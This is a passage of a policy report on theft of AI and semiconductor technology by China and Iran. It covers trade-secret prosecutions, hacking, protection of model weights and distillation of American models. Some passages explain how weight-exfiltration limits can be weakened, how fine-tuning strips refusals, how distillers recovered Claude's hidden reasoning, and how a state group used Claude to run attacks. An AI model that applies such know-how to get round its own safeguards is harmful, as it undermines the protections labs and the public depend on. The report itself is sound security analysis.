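Google nearly missed all of this. In early December 2023 it noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, and an investigator called him. Ding said he was not looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. At the end of the month, someone outside the company told Google about a presentation Ding had given in Beijing. Google cut off his access and contacted the FBI, which searched his house the day before he was due to fly back to China.

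In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. The evidence of a government connection included his talks with state-controlled organisations and his application to a Shanghai government "talent plan" to attract experts from abroad. He wrote in the application that he would help China build computing infrastructure equal to the best in the world.

Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August. The charged thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023, and he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended at the time that they would benefit the Chinese government. The talent-plan application and most of the meetings with state companies came months later. Even then, Chhabria wrote, the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding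 acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He saw no sign that Ding planned to give officials the secrets themselves. Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, quotes him calling it "the rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors won a conviction without enough evidence.

The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, plus about $189,000 in restitution and a fine. This was a light sentence for seven counts. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that another engineer, Chenguang Gong, received 46 months after pleading guilty to a single count, though his files concerned the detection of nuclear missile launches. The Justice Department is appealing to restore Ding's espionage convictions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google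 engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three affiliates under a 2023 act against companies that knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The act requires neither a trial nor proof that a foreign government benefited. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but The Wire China describes an agreement, signed in November 2023, that gave MiraclePlus 7% of the company. Both could be true if MiraclePlus never paid for the stake. Zhisuan is now defunct, so the sanctions can affect only its alleged backers.

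### Phone-processor files and a trip to Iran

In the main Iranian case, prosecutors have not tried to prove espionage. On 19 February 2026, US authorities arrested three Iranian-born engineers in San Jose: Samaneh Ghandali, her younger sister Soroor, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. The sisters had worked at Google, Samaneh as a hardware engineer and Soroor as an intern, before both moved to another technology company. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that Khosravi worked for a different chip designer and had applied to Google several times without success.

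The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* accuses the engineers of taking hundreds of confidential files, including secrets about processor security and cryptography. Some of the files concerned Tensor, the processor in Google's Pixel phones. Tensor is a different chip from the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) that Google uses in its data centres, and the files would probably be of little help to anyone training a frontier model. Iran also has no factory that could make such a processor. The security files might be more useful, because knowing how a phone protects its data helps someone look for weaknesses. Prosecutors have not accused anyone of using the files for that purpose.

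While at Google, the sisters allegedly sent files to channels on an outside messaging platform, each named after one of the three defendants. The files later turned up on personal devices and on work devices at the other two companies. Antena 3's *Trei ingineri din Silicon Valley sunt acuzați de furtul secretelor comerciale* reports that Google told CNBC it detected the theft through routine security monitoring. The company records transfers to outside platforms such as Telegram.

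Google revoked Samaneh Ghandali's access in August 2023. She then allegedly signed a false statement that she had shared nothing confidential outside the company, much as Ding did four months later. Prosecutors say that she and Khosravi looked up how to delete messages and how long a phone company keeps them for use in court. Over the following months, they allegedly photographed hundreds of screens showing confidential documents, a method that leaves no file transfer for the company's software to record.

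The night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, Samaneh Ghandali allegedly took about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work screen, which showed his employer's trade secrets. In Iran, a device linked to her opened the photographs, and Khosravi opened other secret files belonging to his employer.

The Justice Department's announcement does not name any Iranian official, agency or company that asked for or received the files, and it describes no payment. Someone can open a file in Iran without giving it to the Iranian state. The photographs look suspicious, but the couple could have wanted them for their own careers, as Ding said he had wanted his notes. Prosecutors do not have to settle this to prove theft. They have also charged obstruction of justice, which carries up to 20 years in prison, so the alleged cover-up could bring a longer sentence than the theft.

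The three defendants face 14 felony counts in total. They were due back in court on 20 February to settle who would represent them, and no guilty plea or verdict has been reported since.

### Sensors for a drone-navigation company

Prosecutors who can prove a breach of the embargo on Iran do not need to show who benefited. In July 2026 a Boston jury convicted Mahdi Mohammad Sadeghi, an employee of the chipmaker Analog Devices, on three of five counts. He had been arrested in December 2024. The case involved accelerometers, gyroscopes and similar sensors, which measure a vehicle's movement and allow a drone to estimate its position without a satellite signal.

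The U.S. Department of Justice's *Massachusetts Man Convicted of Violating U.S. Sanctions Against Iran* names the recipient as SDRA, a Tehran company founded by Mohammad Abedini. Prosecutors allege that about 99% of SDRA's navigation-system sales in 2021 and 2022 went to the Revolutionary Guard's aerospace force. Abedini set up a Swiss company, Illumove, which signed a contract with Analog Devices to develop a product for evaluating the American company's components. Sadeghi helped arrange the contract, and as an insider he was useful because he knew what a normal customer request looked like.

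In about 2016 Sadeghi asked the Iranian National Elites Foundation, a government body that supports talented Iranians, to fund a company he had co-founded in Massachusetts to make fitness sensors. In return for the foundation's money, he and others set up a company in Iran, which soon signed a contract to buy SDRA's technology.

Sadeghi's lawyer argued that he had only advised an old friend on doing business with Analog Devices, and that nobody had proved the parts reached Iran. The judge barred evidence about a drone attack in Jordan that killed three American soldiers in January 2024, although court documents link the drone's navigation system to Abedini's company. ABC News' *US citizen is found guilty of helping export tech to Iran* (2026) reports that prosecutors acknowledged they had no evidence that Sadeghi knew of any link between the technology and that drone. Abedini, who faces separate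 terrorism charges, is a fugitive and has not stood trial. Italy arrested him on an American warrant but released him in January 2025, apparently in exchange for an Italian journalist held in Iran.

### TSMC's 2-nanometre process

Stolen chip secrets do not always go to a rival state. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers over the alleged theft of secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced at the time. One of them, Chen Li-ming, had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking machines. He allegedly photographed confidential documents that he had got former colleagues to show him. Prosecutors believe he wanted to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines so that they would qualify for TSMC's new production lines. They asked for a 14-year sentence for him.

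Taiwanese prosecutors used a provision of the National Security Act that covers the theft of listed "core" technologies for use abroad. It applies even if the foreign user is a private company in a friendly country, so prosecutors can seek a long sentence without proving what Chhabria found missing in the Ding case. The files also suited the alleged recipient, Tokyo Electron, which already employed people who understood etching and had a machine to adjust. A Chinese or Iranian laboratory without that equipment would have gained far less from the same photographs.

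### What the files leave out

Engineers have a lot of tacit knowledge, which is knowledge they never write down, such as which measurement to distrust, which instruction is out of date, and what a failing machine does an hour before it stops. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. None succeeded using published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built the laser.

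At Ding's trial, Steve Novak, a paid expert for the defence, testified that it was very implausible that anyone could use the 105 alleged trade secrets to replicate Google's system or even parts of it. Some of Ding's Chinese contacts had similar doubts. The investment firm Sinovation Ventures turned down the project Ding was pitching with Rongshu, saying that many technical points were missing and that the implementation needed more explanation. A recruiter had earlier passed on a company's concern that Google's infrastructure was so specialised that its employees might struggle elsewhere.

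No one has really tested how useful the files were. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent them to anyone or opened them after uploading them. Such files can still save a capable team a lot of work, since they record design choices and the reasons for them.

A company that hires the engineer gains some of what the files lack, because the engineer can answer questions and adapt a method to different equipment. When Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether his knowledge of Google's internal library was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but the knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. He was roughly right, since an engineer may take general skills and experience to a new employer, but a specific secret remains protected even if the engineer has memorised it.

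Hiring is also cheap. Rongshu offered Ding about $14,000 a month, far less than the cost of the smuggled servers described earlier. In 2017 SMIC hired Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, as co-chief executive, and two years later it was mass-producing 14-nanometre chips. Liang's career shows how hard it can be to separate lawful hiring from theft. Before he joined SMIC, a Taiwanese court found that he had passed TSMC secrets to Samsung.

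One engineer knows only part of a system, however, so a company that wants to copy a data centre or a chip process may have to recruit a whole team. China can offer them good salaries and modern laboratories. Iran has much less to offer, and the embargo keeps Americans from working for it. Iran's state foundation's deal with Sadeghi looks like an attempt to benefit from an expert abroad without persuading him to come home.

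### Suspicion by origin

Ding, the Ghandali sisters, Khosravi and Sadeghi were all born in China or Iran. Civil rights groups have long objected that American investigators treat ethnicity as grounds for suspicion. Their best evidence is the record of the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in 2018 to combat Chinese economic espionage. Prosecutors increasingly used it to charge academics with failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding. In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* counted 148 defendants, of whom nearly 90% were of Chinese heritage and only about a quarter had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a year after his arrest.

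The department ended the programme the following month. The official in charge said he had found no racial bias, but acknowledged that grouping the cases under one name had created the impression of a lower standard for people with ties to China.

Prosecutors reply that they charge people for what they do. "It is not a crime to want to help China succeed," one of them told Ding's jury. Law360's *USA v. Ding* (2026) reports that Chhabria rejected Ding's claim that the government had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Chinese talent plans recruit heavily among Chinese engineers abroad, so even an impartial investigator would find a disproportionate number of Chinese suspects.

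This reply is convincing when theft charges rest on upload logs and false statements, which would be incriminating regardless of the defendant's nationality. It is weaker when guilt depends on the defendant's loyalties. In the Ghandali case, prosecutors mentioned Khosravi's service in the Iranian army, but that service is compulsory for Iranian men. Sadeghi went on trial while the United States was at war with Iran, and his lawyer asked the jurors not to let the conflict influence them, according to Law360's *Engineer Plotted To Send US Tech To Iran, Jury Is Told*.

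Treating innocent engineers as suspects can also help the rival state. During Ding's fundraising trip, an employee compared their hardships to those of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had trained and worked in the United States. In the 1950s American authorities accused Qian of being a communist, held him under partial house arrest for five years and then deported him to China, where he led the development of its first ballistic missiles.

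## Hacking and the theft of model weights

A state can also steal technology by hacking, which requires neither a job at the victim company nor a visa. The largest such case that American prosecutors have brought against Iran mainly concerns university libraries. China's hackers have more often targeted chip companies, and Western security experts fear that they will target model weights next.

### The Mabna Institute

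On 18 August 2026 American prosecutors announced charges against 17 people connected with the Mabna Institute, a hacking company in Tehran. Nine had faced charges since 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026) alleges that since at least 2013 Mabna has broken into systems at 144 American and 178 foreign universities, at least 53 companies, and at least five American government agencies. The foreign victims included universities in China. None of the defendants is in US custody, according to Help Net Security's *US charges 17 Iranian hackers over 31-terabyte academic data theft* (2026), so a trial is unlikely.

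Prosecutors say the hackers took more than 31 terabytes of data from universities, largely journals, theses, dissertations and electronic books. That figure excludes the employee mailboxes the hackers took from companies and agencies, for which prosecutors give no total. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* already gave the figure as 31.5 terabytes in 2018. The announcements also mention $3.4 billion, which is what American universities spent on such material, not what they lost.

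Mabna's founders allegedly set it up to give Iranian universities and research organisations access to foreign scientific collections. It ran the university campaign for the Revolutionary Guard and worked for other government bodies. One website sold stolen papers inside Iran, and another sold access to foreign university libraries through professors' accounts. Shmuel Gihon, a researcher at the security company Check Point, describes the Guard as "an anchor client rather than a sole owner" in Higher Ed Dive's *DOJ charges 17 in Iran-backed hacking campaign against US colleges, others* (2026).

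Neither announcement mentions AI or chips. The hackers took work from every academic field, so the haul must include some computer science, and the 2018 list of victims includes 11 unnamed technology companies whose mailboxes could have held trade secrets. But AI researchers were already putting most of their papers online for free. Anyone in Tehran could download the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. (Iranian hackers now use AI themselves, mostly to speed up methods they already had, according to Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026).)

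### Intrusions at chip companies

Chinese hackers have been more interested in semiconductors. In 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that a group linked to China had spent more than two years inside the network of the Dutch chipmaker NXP and taken chip designs. NXP said the breach had caused no material damage. The company makes chips for products such as cars and bank cards, so the designs would not have helped anyone build a rival to Nvidia's processors.

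*Phish and Chips*, a report by the security company Proofpoint, says that three Chinese state-sponsored groups targeted Taiwan's chip industry over four months from March 2025. Proofpoint had previously seen only occasional attempts on the chip industry. The targets included companies that design, make and test chips, as well as their suppliers. One group targeted analysts at large investment banks who follow the Taiwanese chip industry. Such analysts may know a lot about a company's capacity, customers and plans, although they don't have circuit designs. Proofpoint considers espionage the most likely motive but does not report what, if anything, the groups stole.

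Taiwan's National Security Bureau also accuses Chinese hackers of trying to steal advanced technology from the science parks where TSMC and other chipmakers have their factories. According to iTnews' *Chinese cyberattacks on Taiwan infrastructure averaged 2.6 million a day in 2025*, the bureau believes China wants to become self-reliant and avoid falling behind the United States. The 2.6 million attacks a day include those on hospitals, banks and other infrastructure, so they don't measure how much chip technology China has obtained. China routinely denies involvement in hacking.

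CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored intrusions against technology companies to hackers linked to China. According to TechInformed, the figure covers April 2025 to March 2026 and includes software and IT services as well as semiconductors. It does not fully support the headline of CrowdStrike's announcement, "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", because an intrusion is not necessarily a successful theft. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks and did not identify the companies (Insurance Journal, 2026). Still, Proofpoint, CrowdStrike and the Taiwanese government all describe the same interest in chips, which fits China's position under the export controls.

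### North Korean remote workers

North Korea gets its people inside foreign companies by having them apply for jobs. The US government believes thousands of North Korean IT workers have taken remote jobs under false or stolen identities, often with help from Americans who keep the company's laptop at home so that the worker appears to be in the United States. One of these helpers, Christina Chapman of Arizona, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. Her scheme placed workers at more than 300 American companies and earned over $17 million.

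The schemes mainly earn wages for the North Korean state, but an employee can also read the employer's files. In a case announced in June 2025, prosecutors alleged that a member of one scheme had accessed the files of a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment and stolen data, including material under military export controls. The case is more closely related to AI than anything in the Mabna announcements. There is no public evidence that North Korea used the files to build anything, and it would struggle to train a large model with the few advanced chips it probably has.

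A false employee at an AI company has a valid account and a reason to use it, so defences designed to keep strangers out do little to stop him.

### The result of a training run in one file

One file of weights holds the result of a whole training run, and copying it takes no factory. Its size, however, gives the company some protection. American companies rarely disclose how many parameters (individual weights) their best models have, but China's Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion, which is a convenient figure for an example. If each parameter takes up one byte, the weights come to one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. At 10 megabits a second, the transfer would take more than nine days:

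(10¹² parameters × 8 bits) ÷ (10⁷ bits per second) = 800,000 seconds ≈ 9.3 days

Transferring the weights would take a little over two hours at a gigabit a second, the speed of an ordinary office connection. At one megabit a second it would take about three months, which is most of the four-month lead that the best closed models typically have over the free ones.

The Mabna hackers had an easier job. They allegedly took far more data, but they took it from 322 universities over about five years, an average of 54 megabytes per university per day, which few network administrators would notice. At that rate, stealing a terabyte of weights from a single company would take about fifty years.

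A laboratory can therefore make theft much harder by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind. Such limits need not disrupt service to customers, because a 500-word answer takes up only about three kilobytes. But a popular service may send hundreds of millions of answers a day, or about a terabyte, so a limit on the whole company's traffic would be too loose to detect theft. The limit has to apply to individual machines or small groups of them.

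This method has weaknesses. A thief can store each parameter in half a byte, which halves the transfer time and usually reduces the model's quality only slightly. An insider might carry the file out on a disk. Laboratories also keep copies in many data centres, some owned by other companies, and their researchers need to move the weights around.

### How well laboratories protect their weights

The usual scale for this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND. Each level describes the most capable attacker that a laboratory could probably stop.

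| Level | Attacker | Typical resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

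RAND's researchers did not think anyone could reach level 5 in 2024. They expected it to take at least five years and to require help from the government's security agencies.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the report relies on two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic responded that defending against advanced state-backed threats would require more investment and cooperation with the government, while OpenAI said it used many layers of protection, including AI tools. In the replies ProtoThema reports, neither company claimed a particular level.

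The rating is believable. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, its own published standard did not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically target the company. If the assessments are right, the two laboratories could probably stop a criminal gang, but a determined Chinese intelligence operation would have a good chance of succeeding.

The scale may now understate what attackers can do, because it measures attacks in people and dollars, and AI has reduced the need for both. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in attacks on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, and had succeeded against a few. Defenders can use AI too, but a laboratory that was safe from a team of ten in 2024 may no longer be safe from a team of that size.

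Better security also slows research. ProtoThema mentions stricter access controls and tighter handling of research data, which affect the engineers trying to release the next model before a competitor does. A company that spends an extra six months on security may lose more to its American rivals than it expects to lose to China, which is an argument for the government to require the work or help pay for it.

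### Known breaches

No government is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, and the breaches made public have been less serious. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of the company's technology. The New York Times later reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and that executives believed he was a private individual. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, reports that the group got in through access meant for a contractor. The group could query the model but is not reported to have obtained its weights.

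Weights have leaked before, though not to state hackers. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the file publicly. A year later, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that the French company had shared early with the customer.

The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. The owner might not notice, and a state that ran the model only on its own servers would have no reason to reveal it. Google failed for more than a year to notice Linwei Ding's uploads to an ordinary personal account. However, Chinese laboratories still go to some trouble to copy American models through paid access, a method that CNAS (2026) notes gets around the defences built to protect weights. A laboratory that had the weights would have less need to do this, because it could generate as many answers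 as it liked on its own machines. Perhaps no one has stolen the weights, or perhaps an intelligence service has and has not shared them with the laboratories.

### What a thief could do with them

A stolen model can run on little hardware if only a few people use it. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters fills 1,000 gigabytes of chip memory. A server with eight Nvidia H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, which is barely enough when the model processes a long text, and one with eight B300s has about 2,300. Even the sixteen A800s that the satellite company Chang Guang used would have up to 1,280 gigabytes together. Iran could therefore probably run a stolen model of this size on one or two smuggled servers. It would need far more chips to offer the model to a whole ministry or to run thousands of copies as automated programmers or hackers.

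The thief would also be free of the owner's safeguards. Some of these are separate programs that check questions and answers on the company's servers, so they would not be in the stolen file. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is learned in training and is part of the weights, but further training, known as fine-tuning, can remove it with a tiny fraction of the original computation. In 2023 researchers removed most of the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Doing the same to a frontier model would cost more, but not enough to deter a government. Fine-tuning can also adapt a model to a particular job, such as reading Persian military documents.

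A thief who wants to stay ahead of the free models has to keep stealing newer ones. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by June 2026 one widely used ranking placed the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at about a fifth of the running cost. Anyone who had stolen GPT-5.5 that spring would therefore have had a model that, by summer, was not much better for many purposes than one available as a free download. A closed model can keep its lead for longer in a speciality such as hacking.

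A Chinese laboratory could get more out of the theft by training the weights further, as Anysphere did lawfully with Kimi K2.5. With enough chips and its own research, it might stay ahead of the free models for some time. Iran has too little compute for that, so within months it would probably find it easier to download a better model.

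## Training a model on a rival's answers

A laboratory that cannot obtain a rival's model weights can still use distillation, which means training its own model on the rival's answers. In 2026 Anthropic and three US government agencies between them accused eight Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission, in some cases with tens of millions of questions. The evidence that this happened is fairly good, but how much the companies gained is harder to establish.

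### Matching probabilities and copying text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a stronger "teacher". If the teacher gives token i the score zᵢ, its probability is

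pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher temperature evens them out, so that the student can learn from the unlikely tokens too. The student's own scores produce probabilities qᵢ at the same temperature, and training adjusts the student to reduce the loss

L = T² × Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

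Suppose the sentence is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra a score of 5, Sydney 3 and Melbourne 1. At T = 1 the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At T = 2 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. An untrained student gives each city a probability of one third, so its loss at T = 2 is 4 × 0.266, or about 1.06. Training then raises the student's probability for Canberra, lowers Sydney's slightly and lowers Melbourne's more. The student learns from one sentence both the right answer and which wrong answer the teacher scores higher.

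Outsiders normally can't do this with a closed model, because they would need the teacher's score for every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 or more. Paid services return text, and at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, where he suggests "synthetic data" as a better name for what people now call distillation. The student simply learns to predict the teacher's text, with the loss

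L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question and yₜ is token t of the teacher's answer. In the Australian example, the customer receives only the word "Canberra". The student's loss is −log(1/3), about 1.10, and training raises the probability of Canberra while lowering those of Sydney and Melbourne equally. The customer could estimate the teacher's probabilities by asking 1,000 times and counting roughly 867 Canberras, 117 Sydneys and 16 Melbournes, but this would be expensive for a single token.

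Real campaigns collect much longer answers. A laboratory might send 100,000 faulty programs to a strong model, test the repairs and train on the ones that work. The most valuable text is the model's reasoning, because it shows the student model every step. American companies hide most of this reasoning, so distillers ask the model to explain how it might have reached an answer it has already given. A strong model can also write practice tasks for the student or grade its work.

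### Transfer stations

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A laboratory in Beijing therefore needs an intermediary, usually a transfer station, which is a reseller that holds accounts with American AI companies. The laboratory sends its question to the reseller, which removes anything that identifies the sender, submits the question from one of its own accounts, and passes back the answer. To the American company, the customer appears to be in Singapore or Japan.

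The larger resellers spread their traffic over so many accounts that losing one hardly matters. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Operators open accounts under false identities, and some pay with stolen cards or use access keys stolen from legitimate companies. They also buy fixed-price subscriptions in bulk and share them, which can be much cheaper than paying by the token.

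Many people use transfer stations for purposes other than distillation. They may be Chinese programmers who want a better coding assistant, or criminals. Anthropic found, for example, that a group of dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people used accounts from Chinese resellers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a paper from the Washington think tank SCSP, cautions that the presence of a transfer station does not prove that every customer is distilling. But some operators keep copies of their customers' conversations and sell them. A laboratory that buys these copies gets the answers without contacting the American company.

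### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accusations

In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek's app became the most popular free app on the iPhone, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling OpenAI's models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers, according to Just Security.

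On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get Claude's answers to more than 16 million requests. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and information from other companies. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude for harmless replacements for answers about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid such subjects. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

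Anthropic made the next accusation in a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. According to The Standard, it wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts in about six weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave much larger figures and added Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime to the companies accused.

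| Company | Disclosure in 2026 | Period | Exchanges with Claude (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | 13 million |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
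| Z.ai | September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures should not be added together. Not every exchange produced an answer to copy. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. If this is accurate, two of China's best-known laboratories sent sensitive Chinese and Russian data to an American company, apparently without their customers' knowledge. The data included camera footage of a man in Chengdu, submitted by someone with probable links to the Chinese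 army, and working passwords for a Russian government database connected with the defence ministry.

Both companies allegedly found a way to recover reasoning that Anthropic hides. Claude returns a coded reference to its full reasoning, which Anthropic's servers can use to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. The companies saved the references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text.

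Only Anthropic can see its own records, and it has a commercial interest in discrediting cheaper competitors. But OpenAI has made similar complaints about DeepSeek, and Anthropic has published specific details, such as numbers of accounts and the versions of Qwen that Alibaba allegedly trained.

### The joint advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI officially backed the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed the American models each had used. They described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The Next Web's *US intelligence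 advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the government could be aware of the distillation without directing it.

The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek used doesn't fit their own dates. They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company used twelve American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train its R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, too late to help train the original V3 or R1 and after the period the agencies give. Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out a month after R1. Only some of the GPT-4 models were available in time.

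Perhaps the agencies meant the whole R1 and V3 series, since DeepSeek kept releasing updated versions under those names until late 2025. In that case the listed models may be right and the date "mid-2025" wrong. Whatever the explanation, the list offers little information about the original R1. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The objection may be fair, but the figure comes from the original V3 report, which is older than most of the models on the list.

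The entry for Moonshot has smaller problems. It lists gpt-oss-20b as a source, but that is an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away under a licence permitting this kind of use. NSA, CISA and FBI also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving a model of that class, an attempt by Z.ai. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic lacks or did not publish. These errors and discrepancies are a reason not to treat the advisory's model lists as precise, though they don't clear anyone of the 2026 campaigns.

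China rejects the accusations. Liu Chang, a spokesman for its embassy, called them a deliberate attack on the country's AI development. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has also threatened countermeasures if the United States uses the issue to hold back Chinese AI. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

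### How much the student learns

Some of the best evidence comes from a lawful case, in which DeepSeek used answers from R1 to train smaller versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME, an American mathematics competition; MATH, a set of mostly easier competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
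|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student comes close to its teacher on all three tests. The smallest gets most of its teacher's score on MATH but barely a third of it on AIME, so an easy test can make a distilled model look far better than it is. R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for any one token, but it has 671 billion in total, and the extra capacity helps it remember facts.

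Training a model on a rival's answers takes surprisingly little text. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens. In Interconnects, Lambert assumes that each exchange in Anthropic's February figures contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives a total of 150 to 400 billion, nearly all of it attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot. Olmo 3, an open American model he helped to build, learned from about 20 billion tokens of such examples. He considers 150 to 400 billion tokens enough to improve a model meaningfully, but considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

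Lambert wrote that in February. DeepSeek's known traffic in two weeks of July was 80 times as large, so his judgement of DeepSeek may no longer hold. On his assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. Much of that would be repetition, because Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary programming work, and each request in a long coding session resends the conversation so far.

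The number of answers a laboratory collects is a poor guide to how much they will help its model. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher model's answers, for reasons that are hard to predict. A laboratory has to work out which answers to keep, how to mix them with its other data and when in training to use them.

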